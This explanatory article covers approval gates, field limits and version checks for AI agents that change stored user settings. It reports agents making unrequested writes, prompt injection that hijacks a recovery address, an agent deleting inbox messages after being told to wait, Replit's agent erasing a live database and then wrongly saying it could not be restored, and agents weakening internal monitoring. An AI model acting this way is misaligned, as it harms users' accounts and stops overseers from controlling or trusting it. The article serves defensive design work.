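# Approval, field limits and audit records for AI agents that change user settings

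## What happens when an AI agent changes a stored setting

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines agents more broadly as systems "capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". Some of those actions, such as booking a flight, are easy to notice. Others change a stored setting, a value that software keeps for a user or an organisation and applies until someone changes it. Examples include notification choices, the recovery address on an email account, the sharing permissions on a folder and a company's sign-in rules. Developers control such changes by asking a person to approve them, limiting which values the agent can write,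 and keeping a record of what it did.

### From a sentence to a saved value

The model inside an agent cannot change a stored setting directly. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a tool call, a structured request that names one of the available tools and fills in the inputs. The developer's application runs the matching code and sends back the result, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for that company's models in five steps, from the request that lists the available tools to the final reply.

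Some tool calls only read stored data, while others write, meaning they create, change or delete it. Chi's *Human-in-the-loop for every write tool* offers a rough test, which counts an action as a read if closing the browser tab would undo it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard through which applications offer tools to models, lets developers label a tool as read-only and treats any tool without a label as one that writes. The label is only a hint, because whoever supplies a tool can mark it read-only even if it deletes files.

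Take an invented online service that keeps one settings record for each user. One user's record stands at version 41. The version is a counter that goes up by one whenever anyone saves the record, which holds six fields:

| Field | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `marketing_email` | on | whether the service sends the user advertising |
| `security_alerts` | on | whether the service warns the user about a new sign-in |
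| `timezone` | the user's own | the times on the user's screen |
| `language` | the user's own | the language of menus and messages |
| `recovery_email` | the user's second address | where the service sends a link if the user loses the password |
| `data_sharing` | off | whether the service passes the user's data to other companies |

The user opens the service's assistant and types "stop the marketing emails". The rest takes a few seconds:

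1. The application sends the sentence to the model, along with descriptions of two tools. One fetches the settings record and the other updates it.
2. The model returns a tool call for the fetching tool. This is a read action.
3. The application's code fetches the record and passes version 41 back to the model.
4. The model returns a tool call for the updating tool, with `marketing_email` as the field and off as the new value. Nothing in the account has changed yet.
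5. The application's code runs the update. The database now holds `marketing_email` = off, and the record moves to version 42.
6. The application passes the result to the model, which writes the user a short confirmation.

The agent's confirmation is only generated text, and the user would have stopped getting advertising even without it. When the service next sends a campaign, its mailing software looks up the field, finds it set to off and skips this user, without using a language model.

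Between steps 4 and 5, ordinary code written by a developer can delay, trim or refuse the request. Most of what a developer can do about a bad change happens there. This is harder when the agent works through a web browser. Anthropic lists browser and desktop control among the tools a model can call, and a model using them may request a click somewhere on a page. The code that carries out the call then receives a click with no field name, and the settings page receives what looks like the user's own click.

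### Why a small change can matter so much

When an AI agent saves a wrong setting, the setting stays in effect after the conversation ends, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can see and question. Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to change "external state", meaning that it can make persistent and often irreversible changes outside its own code.

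Most changes to settings are easy to reverse once someone notices them. Anyone who sees that `marketing_email` is wrong can change it back in seconds. But if the agent had turned off `security_alerts` during a conversation about marketing emails, the change would have no effect for weeks, until a stranger signed in to the account and the service sent no warning. By then, the user would probably have forgotten the conversation.

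The change is also hard to notice because it is only one word. Off is a valid value for `security_alerts`, so no error message appears and no file goes missing. Nothing in the six fields shows whether the user chose a value or an agent saved it by mistake.

Changing a single value can have serious consequences. Whoever controls the address in `recovery_email` can request a reset link and take over the account. On a sales platform, one account number determines where a seller's earnings go. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screens, includes several settings changes in its catalogue of unintended behaviour: weakening an application's security features, turning off automatic updates, altering firewall rules and changing public-facing account settings. The catalogue defines what to look for, but the evidence on how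 often agents do such things unprompted comes mostly from related kinds of work.

### Four ways the change goes wrong

The agent may misread the request. On the sample record, it sets `security_alerts` to off and leaves `marketing_email` on, so the user still gets marketing email but no longer gets security alerts.

The most detailed figures on misreading come from office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models the same 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, once each, for 2,211 runs. For every task, the researchers listed in advance which writes the user had authorised, down to the object and the field. A program then compared that list with the writes the model had carried out, not with the model's own description of its work. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous. For instance, a user asks to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails from Alice have that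 subject. The correct response was to ask, and every model had been explicitly instructed to do so when a request was unclear. In 38.8% of the runs on these ambiguous tasks, the model carried out a write anyway.

"Stop the marketing emails" is a relatively easy request because only one field fits it. If the user had typed "stop the emails", the agent would have had to choose between changing one field and changing two.

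An agent can also understand a request and carry it out, but then make changes the user didn't ask for. On the sample record, the agent turns off `marketing_email` as the user asked, then also turns off `security_alerts` because it infers that the user wants fewer emails. The second write is a collateral change, which is a change to stored data that nobody asked for, made while carrying out a request.

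*Task Success Is Not Enough* also includes tasks designed to elicit this behaviour. In one, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the model also comments on a linked internal ticket. Models made an unauthorised write in 11.0% of the runs on such tasks, and in 15.2% of all runs. Of the runs scored as meeting the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised write. However, that figure includes ambiguous tasks, which had no goal to meet, so the scoring program counted their goals as met whatever the model did. On the 156 tasks with a clear request, the figure is 4.1%, which is the better estimate of how often a model does what the user asked but also makes an unauthorised write.

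It is hard to say whether the 4.1% figure carries over to settings. The rate of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, and the models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest. When the target object was in an email thread, a recurring series or a family of linked tickets, 22.1% of runs went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 9.4% when it stood more or less alone. A settings record puts unrelated fields side by side, and none of the tasks tested quite that arrangement. The measure also covers only whether the user had authorised a write, not whether the write did any harm.

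Some writes that the user never mentioned are harmless by design, such as moving the version from 41 to 42. *Task Success Is Not Enough* exempts a small set of such bookkeeping writes for this reason. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades an agent's work with a more detailed scheme. It has one tag for collateral changes that the task made necessary, and others for expanded scope, unauthorised writes and silent assumptions. It also records whether the agent disclosed each change to the user. If the user approves an expansion midway through the task, the scheme attributes it to the user.

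Sometimes the instruction comes from an attacker. To find out which emails the user means, the agent opens a recent advertisement containing a hidden line addressed to AI assistants. The agent follows it and changes `recovery_email` in the sample record to the attacker's address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, it works because language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

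The maintainers discuss the problem mainly as a route to data theft. They borrow a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison that the danger arises when one agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. An attack that changes a setting requires only an agent that reads the attacker's text and has a tool for updating settings, even if it can't send messages. The mail tool and the settings tool may each look safe alone, so a developer who reviews them one at a time could easily miss the risk of combining them.

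Finally, the agent may correctly follow an instruction from someone who does not own the account. On the sample record, a stranger tells the support assistant that the old address no longer works, and the agent replaces `recovery_email` with the one the stranger supplies. Meta's support chatbot made a similar error in 2026, when it reset Instagram credentials without independently verifying identity, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Whittaker reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) that thousands of people lost control of accounts that lacked two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in).

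### The Hatch password change

Reports of an agent changing a real person's setting, outside a benchmark and without an attacker, are rarer. One concerns a consumer agent that Meta tested on its own staff under the internal name Hatch and then released as Muse (The Straits Times, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*). The Information first reported the story in *Inside Meta’s Efforts*. In Kumari's retelling, *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, a Meta employee reported in August 2026 that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password for the employee's health-tracking account without the employee's consent.

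A password is a stored setting like any other, except that its owner is likely to notice a change at the next sign-in. The Gmail detail matters because many websites let anyone who can open the owner's mailbox choose a new password through a reset link, so an agent with permission to read mail in one service may be able to change a password in another. Hatch may have taken this route, which would fit Kumari's report that Meta has introduced a vault for password-reset links and two-factor codes, but this is a guess. Kumari argues that access is not permission, so a user who lets an agent read messages in an inbox has not agreed that it may change account details.

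The case is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account of an internal complaint about an unreleased product, and neither Kumari nor Drecksler (2026), in *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent*, says what the employee had asked for. Neither mentions an outsider, so it is more likely that the agent misread the request or went beyond it. Drecksler also cites a person familiar with the work who said the incident happened before Meta added its current approval step.

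In the same tests, Hatch sent an email that Drecksler says it had been told to clear first. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were also told to ask about unclear requests, but often made changes without asking. A model may not follow such instructions, so the controls that matter are in the software around it. An approval gate holds the agent's proposed write until an authorized person approves or rejects it. A field restriction lets a write change only the fields that the restriction lists. An audit log records what changed, which agent changed it, for whom, and who approved it.

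## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

An agent may read a dozen records to answer one question, so software that stopped for a person's approval at every tool call would be close to useless. Developers instead sort actions in advance, commonly using the three checks described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026). The software first refuses any action that a rule prohibits, then runs any remaining action on a list of safe ones. Any other action needs a person's approval.

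The order in which the software checks rules matters when a request matches more than one. Suppose the developer of the sample service lets the agent update the settings record but forbids it to write `recovery_email`. A request to change the recovery address matches both rules. The software checks refusals first, so the request fails. If it checked permissions first, the broader rule would let the request through. Anthropic's own agent software also checks refusals first, and a rule against a tool blocks that tool even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

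Sending changes that no rule covers to a person handles the cases the developer did not foresee. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that also asks a person when its classifier is unsure or fails to answer. The classifier is a language model that reads each tool's name and description and sorts the tool by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting. It doesn't look at the inputs of a particular call. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped got through, and asking a person about the uncertain cases only cut that to 11%.

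A settings tool would be hard for such a program to handle, because the sample service uses one tool to update all six fields. A rule based only on the tool's name can't distinguish a change of language from a change of recovery address, so it has to check the field inside the call.

Telling the agent to ask first is no substitute for these checks. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox.

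### Four tests for sorting a change

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage they would do if wrong. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, uses similar tests when it asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reversibility is harder to judge for settings, because almost any setting can go back to its old value but the effects it had in the meantime may be permanent. If `data_sharing` is on for a week, turning it off doesn't retrieve the data already shared.

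Whom the change affects also matters, because a wrong sign-in rule can lock out a whole company while a wrong language setting bothers one person. Yan separates actions that stay within the user's own environment from those that reach other people, money or the physical world.

The last test is whether the user explicitly asked for the change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict version of this test for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. "Clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Under Anthropic's *Permission modes*, an approval given in conversation must likewise name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. By that standard, "tidy up my notifications" would not authorise an agent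 to turn off `security_alerts`.

An agent sometimes needs to ask for approval even when the user has explicitly requested the action. In Yan's example, a user who tells an agent to book an airport ride may still want it to check before spending the money.

The table applies the tests to five changes on the sample record. The rule in the last two columns is a reasonable suggestion and does not come from any vendor.

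| Change | Can the user undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Whom it affects | If the user asked for exactly this | If the user did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `language` to another language | Yes, once they find the menu | Nuisance | The user | Run it | Ask |
| `marketing_email` to off | Yes | The user misses an offer | The user, and the service's marketing | Run it | Ask |
| `security_alerts` to off | The value, but not a missed warning | A stranger's sign-in goes unnoticed | The user | Ask | Refuse |
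| `data_sharing` to on | The value, but not the data already sent | Loss of privacy | The user and the companies that receive the data | Ask | Refuse |
| `recovery_email` to a new address | Only while they can still sign in | Loss of the account | The user and whoever holds the new address | Ask | Refuse |

A good approval rule checks both the field and its new value, because the direction of a change matters as much as the field. Turning `security_alerts` on or `data_sharing` off, for example, carries little risk.

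A developer can fill in most of the table before deployment, because the harm from a mistake, such as a wrong recovery address, is the same in every conversation. But a person or another model has to judge whether the user asked for a change, because that depends on the conversation.

Under the table's rules, the agent refuses high-harm changes the user didn't request, because asking for approval is a weak filter for them. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or deny every action, and its members approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Many of those actions look helpful, so people may accept them without having wanted them beforehand, and some participants may have been glad to get the lounge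 pass. For a recovery address, a single careless approval can do too much harm.

People who use agents at work apply similar tests informally. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the permission questions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant one with a clearly limited scope. One interviewee refused to let an agent change "any kind of settings", and another would probably change system settings by hand.

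### What three products let through

Commercial products differ in which changes need approval. Blue, a service for keeping an organisation's records in shared workspaces, lets the user choose a mode before sending a message. According to Blue's *Safety and Approvals*, the assistant in Plan mode can investigate and recommend steps but changes no data. In Ask mode, every change waits for approval. In Auto mode, after a safety check has classified a change, it can run without a prompt if it is reversible and affects a single item. Bulk, destructive, irreversible and uncertain changes wait for a person's approval.

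Blue interprets "destructive" broadly. Moving a record to the trash needs approval even though the user can get the record back, because the move changes what colleagues see and how their workflows run. Blue's approach is weaker on small edits with large effects. Turning off `security_alerts` is a reversible write to one item, so a scheme that checked only reversibility and the number of items would run it without asking for approval. Blue's category for uncertain writes might catch this, but its documentation doesn't define "uncertain".

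Divi, a website builder from the company Elegant Themes, does not give the user this choice. Elegant Themes' *Approvals and Risk Levels in the Divi AI Agent* describes three levels: Safe, Moderate and Destructive. Most of the agent's actions are Moderate, such as adding a module, writing text or adjusting a design, and nearly all of these run without a prompt. Destructive actions always require approval. Moderate actions require confirmation "when configured", but Divi sets that configuration when it builds each action. Users have no setting to turn approvals off.

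This is stricter than it sounds, because the edits that don't need approval are drafts. Nothing on the page becomes permanent until someone saves it, and saving is a Destructive action, which needs approval. Changes to theme options, global variables and the settings that adapt a site to different screen sizes are also Destructive. Five Moderate actions need approval too, including creating a page and making a preset the default for a module. Elegant Themes says each one creates something that persists and gets used elsewhere. That is close to the definition of a stored setting, and it is a better way to decide which settings changes need approval than asking whether they destroy anything.

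Agno, a framework for building agents, sorts actions by who, if anyone, must approve them. Reading files or querying a database needs no approval. Sending an email or modifying a record needs approval from the person who asked for it. Issuing a refund, granting permissions or deleting customer data needs an administrator's approval, since someone who requests a $10,000 refund should not also approve it. Developers can also require both approvals for one action, or let an action run and only record it.

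Following Agno's advice would require a confirmation prompt for every field in the sample record, even `language`, because each change modifies a record. Agno doesn't enforce this automatically. Developers have to mark each tool that needs confirmation, and unmarked tools run without it.

Other products rely on labels that come with the tool. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, calls to a tool labeled "destructive" always need approval, even if the tool is also labeled read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This is cautious, but it still relies on the supplier to label the tool honestly.

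### Asking before every write

Some developers would require approval for every write instead of sorting them. The title of Chi's guide recommends a person in the loop "for every write tool", and Agno argues that even reversible actions benefit from an "are you sure?". The main argument for this is simplicity, since a rule that covers all writes needs no classifier and no list of safe actions that could be wrong. The user also sees each mistake before it takes effect, which matters for settings because a wrong value can go unnoticed for weeks.

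Critics answer that constant prompts teach people to click without reading. An interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic makes the same complaint about its own product, where users approve 97% of prompts, though most of those prompts probably concern routine commands that should be approved. Frequent prompts also drive people to turn them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

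Both sides have a point, and the right answer probably depends on how often the prompt appears. A programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day will tire of confirming them, but a person who changes a notification setting twice a year will not. Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from coding, so it applies less to an assistant inside a settings page than critics sometimes imply. Three proposals are meant to keep a person in charge with fewer prompts.

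An agent can list everything it intends to do and ask for approval once. Claude Code's plan mode lets the agent read files and write a plan but normally blocks edits until the user approves it. The user can then let the agent proceed with little interruption, review each edit separately, or send the plan back for more work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangerous actions, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one.

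Plans work well for settings changes because the user can see the full extent of the change before approving it. If the plan is "Turn off `marketing_email` and leave the other fields alone", the user would easily notice an added write to `security_alerts`. But in Claude Code, the options that let the agent proceed also switch the session into a more permissive mode, so one approval covers the planned edits and perhaps some that the plan never mentioned. Blue instead ties approval to specific actions. If one request produces several writes, a single approval runs the whole group, but a reply that narrows the request, such as "only the urgent ones", doesn't count as approval for any of them.

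The user can also give standing permission, approving a kind of action once so that the approval covers later ones. The familiar form is "always allow", and a narrower version lasts only for the current session. Standing permission did poorly in Yan's experiment, though it should suit people who know what they want. Another group of participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided every action separately.

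The rules had little effect because most participants put off the decision. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left participants to decide when the agent tried to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw, and only 15 more ran automatically under "allow" rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan counted the time spent writing them, the saving in total time was too small to be reliable.

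This result calls for caution because only 35 people wrote rules, and Yan added some of those people after the random assignment had ended. Nothing they approved had real consequences. They spent only about two minutes making decisions, too little time for fatigue to build up or for standing rules to become useful. Still, the result weakens the assumption that people who write their own rules will be better protected by them.

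Time limits matter because permission is easier to give than to withdraw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research proposals and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents did better, but there were exceptions such as Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork. When Michael and Roesner tested it in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. Some research systems infer a standing permission from a user's past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because a user may have approved a run of requests out of tiredness or to meet a deadline.

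The remaining proposal is to have another model make the routine decisions. Claude Code's auto mode is the most thoroughly documented example. It first checks each action against the user's own rules. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder then run without review. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to let the action run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic, it does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive tool results, which keeps hostile text on web pages away from it. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only if that first decision is to block. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in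 a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The longer reasoning makes the classifier block fewer calls wrongly but miss more cases in which an agent goes too far. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent. The classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request, or approval of an earlier action, as permission for this one. It is also hard for a model to judge whether the user explicitly asked for an action.

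Auto mode's results look better in later tests. When a research vendor planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic made the mode the default on most plans in August 2026, and said in October that it would extend it to most of its Claude apps. The company has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, and it designed or commissioned these tests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

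In the third group of Yan's independent experiment, a model screened the agent's actions and passed doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46.1% of them. For changes that nobody requested, this favours a classifier that blocks the action and sends the agent back, rather than one that only refers the case to a person.

Screening also makes it harder for users to know who is deciding. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes let an action run without asking, even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". Users could not turn this off without blocking the tool. Codex had a setting for model review, which was off by default. OpenAI says the reviewing model decides requests in the user's place but does not widen what the agent can reach.

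### Settings that govern the agent itself

Some stored settings control which tools the agent may use, which of its actions need approval, whether a monitor watches it and whether a log records its work. The four tests tend to underrate changes to these settings. For example, adding one line to a list of safe actions is easy to undo and harms nobody at the time, but it weakens the check on every later action. An agent that can edit its own approval rules can exempt itself from them. If an agent turns off its own log, restoring the log later won't recover what happened while it was off.

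An agent can weaken oversight without being hostile. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Vendors respond by placing these settings under separate rules. Claude Code keeps a list of protected paths, which are files and folders that the agent can't edit under the usual rules. They include its own configuration folder and the stored copy of the rules that an employer sets for its staff. Anthropic says the software checks for protected paths before it reads the user's list of allowed actions, so an "allow" rule in a settings file cannot approve such an edit in advance. Depending on the mode, the edit goes to the user or to the classifier for approval. In a restricted session, the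 classifier can't approve it.

By default, auto mode's classifier also blocks attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions. It blocks writes to session transcripts, the files that record what the agent did, but the agent may still read them.

Where a setting is stored can also protect it. Claude Code ignores an instruction in a project's settings files to start in auto mode or in the mode that skips prompts. The user has to put that instruction in their personal settings or give it when starting the program. The switch that removes the prompt for the most destructive deletions works only if it is set in the environment that launches the program, which a running session can't change.

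Anthropic documents a gap in these protections. In the mode that skips permission prompts, writes to protected paths run immediately, so a user who picks that mode to save time also lets the agent change its own rules. An administrator can disable the mode for a whole organisation.

A simpler option for the sample service is to store the assistant's permissions and log outside the six-field record, where the updating tool cannot reach them, and let the user change them only on a page that the assistant cannot operate. Approval prompts for those settings would then not appear in the conversation, so a tired user could not approve one without reading it.

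## How an approval gate holds, releases or cancels a change

When a rule sends a change to a person for approval, something has to stop the agent from making the change before that person decides. Telling the agent to wait is unreliable. Summer Yue, the safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her real inbox, had told it "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and the agent lost the instruction. Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, but it kept running commands, and she had to run to the computer.

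A model can also ignore a restriction it still has. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on 48 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask, explain or refuse. In one scenario about deleting files, several models chose not to act when they only had to state a decision, but called the deletion tool when they could use it. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes a more damaging case from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit had been told repeatedly to freeze all changes, but it ran a destructive command against a live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze existed only as instructions, and the agent's credentials gave it access to the live data.

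An approval gate sits in the developer's code, between the tool call and the write, so it does not depend on the model's memory or judgement. Even if the model loses track of its instructions and makes the same tool call ten times, the write won't happen without approval.

### The steps of the gate

The gate needs one routine for the moment when the model requests a write and another for the moment when a decision comes back:

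```
when the model requests a write:
    change = { id, field, old_value, new_value, version, decide_by }
    save change and its digest, with state = PENDING
    show change to the approver

when a decision on that change comes back:
    if state is not PENDING:                ignore the decision
    if now is later than decide_by:         close(EXPIRED)
    if the decision is "refuse":            close(REFUSED, reason)
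    if decision.digest != digest(change):   close(VOID)
    state = RUNNING
    result = write(field, new_value,
                   only if the record is still at version,
                   key = id,
                   give up 15 minutes after the approval)
    close(result)

close(outcome): store the outcome, log it, tell the model, stop
```

Suppose the user asks the assistant in the sample service to make their work address the recovery address. The first routine intercepts the call to the updating tool and saves the field name, the old and new addresses and version 41. The settings record does not change yet. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system with 85 tools that does much the same, suspending the request and storing a snapshot of its inputs. Approval is the fifth of six steps in that system. It comes after the software has checked that the inputs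 are well formed, that the agent's role may use the tool and that the object is within the agent's reach, and has assessed the risk. The approver therefore doesn't have to review requests that would fail anyway.

The state label keeps a change from running twice when the user approves it twice, for instance on a phone and again on a laptop. Microsoft (2026) advises developers whose agents change outside systems to let only pending actions run. The second tap does nothing because the change is already running. The label also makes cancelling possible. Yue's orders to stop were more text for a model to read, whereas a cancel button can mark the pending change as closed in the database, after which no decision can release it. Once the write has run, it is too late to cancel and the user has to undo the change.

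The software should take the outcome it stores from the settings record, not from the model. After the Replit deletion, the agent told its user that rolling back was impossible, but the restore worked. Pan and Hou's tools reread the affected data after a write and compare it with what the agent set out to do.

### Where the gate can sit

Developers often put the gate in the agent framework, the library that passes messages to the model and runs its tool calls. *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes one such feature, which is still labelled experimental. A developer marks a tool as needing confirmation, and the framework pauses it until a yes-or-no answer or structured data arrives. The answer may come from "a user or other system", so the developer has to make sure that a person gives it.

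An agent framework is a convenient place for the gate because the approval question can appear in the existing conversation. But the gate covers only calls that pass through that framework. According to UT Austin's lecture, a developer's own program that contacts an outside service directly is not making a tool call, so no permission rule in the agent software applies to it. An agent that is allowed to write and run scripts can bypass the gate in the same way if a script can use the service's credentials. A second agent built on another framework can also bypass it.

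Moving the gate to the tool server, the program that offers tools to agents, closes some of these routes because every agent that connects to the server goes through the same check. Glean, a company whose assistant searches and updates a firm's other software, does this for developers who use its tools inside Claude Code. According to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, its software still asks the user to confirm a write when Claude Code is in auto mode or has its own prompts switched off. The user can remove the requirement for a particular application, but only in Glean's settings.

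But a tool server usually has no screen of its own. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* explains that a server following the Model Context Protocol sends its question to the agent's software, which shows it to the user and returns the reply. The server has no direct contact with the user, so careless or hostile agent software could answer on the user's behalf. The protocol also lets a server send the user to a separate web page, which avoids the problem if the agent can't operate that page. Neither method stops an agent that reaches the settings by another route, such as a second tool server with the same access.

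The application that owns the settings can enforce approval most broadly. In the sample service, the code that saves the record would refuse any write from an agent without a matching approval, whichever framework, server or script sent it. This works only if the application can tell an agent's request from the user's, which it usually can't when the agent clicks through the user's own browser. Anyone with direct access to the database bypasses the application. Only the owner of the service can build this gate, so a firm that connects an agent to another company's product has to put its gate in the framework or the tool server instead. It should at least give the agent credentials that can't change settings any other way.

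Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud, has a built-in approval gate and also lets developers move the decision into the application. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes the built-in gate, which the developer switches on for a particular function. When the agent decides to call that function, Bedrock sends the application the function's name, the proposed inputs and a unique ID. The application asks the user to choose CONFIRM or DENY and returns the answer in a field called `confirmationState`. The function runs only if the user confirms. AWS recommends user confirmation partly as a defence against prompt injection.

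The alternative is return of control. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes an exchange that begins the same way, with the call and an ID going to the application. The application then runs the function with its own code, or declines to, and sends the result back under the same ID so the agent can continue. This is the stronger design for the sample service because the service's own code makes the write and can apply every check in the pseudocode. It takes more work to build and gives less precise control, since a developer turns it on for a whole group of actions rather than for one function.

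### Tying an approval to one exact change

The scope of an approval depends on what it refers to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agent products involve people, found that several products, including ChatGPT Actions and a pause function in the LangChain framework, attach approval to the tool rather than to the literal command. If the sample service's software recorded only that the user had approved the updating tool, an approval to change `language` would also allow a write to `recovery_email`.

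UT Austin's design ties the approval to the contents of the change instead. The software writes out the proposed change in full and computes a digest, a short code derived from the text. SHA-256, the method in the lecture's example, turns text of any length into 64 characters. Altering one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The approval stores this digest with the approver's identity, the time, an expiry 15 minutes later and a single-use random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old approval. Just before making the change, the software recomputes the digest and stops if it differs from the stored one.

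Any edit to an approved change has to void the approval, even if the edit looks trivial. A recovery address with one wrong letter may belong to a stranger, and a program comparing two versions of a change can't reliably tell which differences a person would care about. The lecture applies the same logic to goals. A person who approves "fix grades and notify everyone" has not yet seen which grades will change or who will get the email, because the agent works those out while it runs.

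Strict matching is hard to use in practice because models rarely phrase the same call the same way twice. *DelegationBench* used a strict rule to check whether each call reproduced a specified action, and the rule rejected 477 of 1,133 calls. An automated sort found that 357 of the rejected calls differed only in how the model had written them. Of the rest, 59 changed a value, 17 changed the target, 38 were narrower or safer, and 6 left out an input. Sixty-six of the rejected calls came from the part of the test covering what models do after approval.

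Those numbers are a good reason never to ask the model for the call a second time. If the software waits for approval and then lets the model request the write again, it must either block many harmless rewordings or accept calls that may contain a new value. Microsoft's rule avoids this because the server runs the change it stored when it asked for approval, and ignores any copy that the browser sends back with the approval.

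A service that stores the change and its approval in one well-protected database arguably doesn't need a digest, since the approval can refer to the change by its ID. A digest helps when the change and the approval are in different systems, or when someone might alter the stored change between the approval request and the write. It works only if the software computes it from the same values it shows the approver.

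### When the record changes after the approval

The approved change can stay exactly the same while the record around it moves on. In this example, the user has asked the assistant to replace the recovery address with their work address:

| Time | What happens | Version of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes the work address. The software saves the proposed change, which names version 41. | 41 |
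| 10:02 | The user approves on a phone. The database is briefly unavailable, so the write has to wait. | 41 |
| 10:04 | The database is back. The user remembers that they are about to change jobs, opens the settings page on a laptop and saves a relative's address instead. | 42 |
| 10:05 | The software sends the approved write, which still names version 41. The server refuses it. | 42 |

Without the check, the write at 10:05 would replace the address the user had just typed with one they no longer wanted, and the log would record the change as properly approved. Programmers call this a lost update. The expiry wouldn't prevent this, because the approval is only three minutes old.

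Web services have a standard way to make the check. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the current definition of the protocol that browsers and servers use, let a server attach a version tag, called an ETag, to the data it sends out. A program that wants to change the data sends the tag back in a line headed `If-Match`:

```
PATCH /settings
If-Match: "41"

{ "recovery_email": "(the work address)" }
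```

The server first compares the tag with the current one. If they differ, it changes nothing and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed".

A developer can't assume that every server does this. The standard contains the word "MUST", but Thomson (2025), replying to a Microsoft engineer on the HTTP maintainers' mailing list, agreed that the obligation applies only to servers that choose to support `If-Match`. Other servers may ignore the line and save the stale write without any error. Before relying on the check, a developer can test it by deliberately sending a write with an old tag to see whether the server refuses it.

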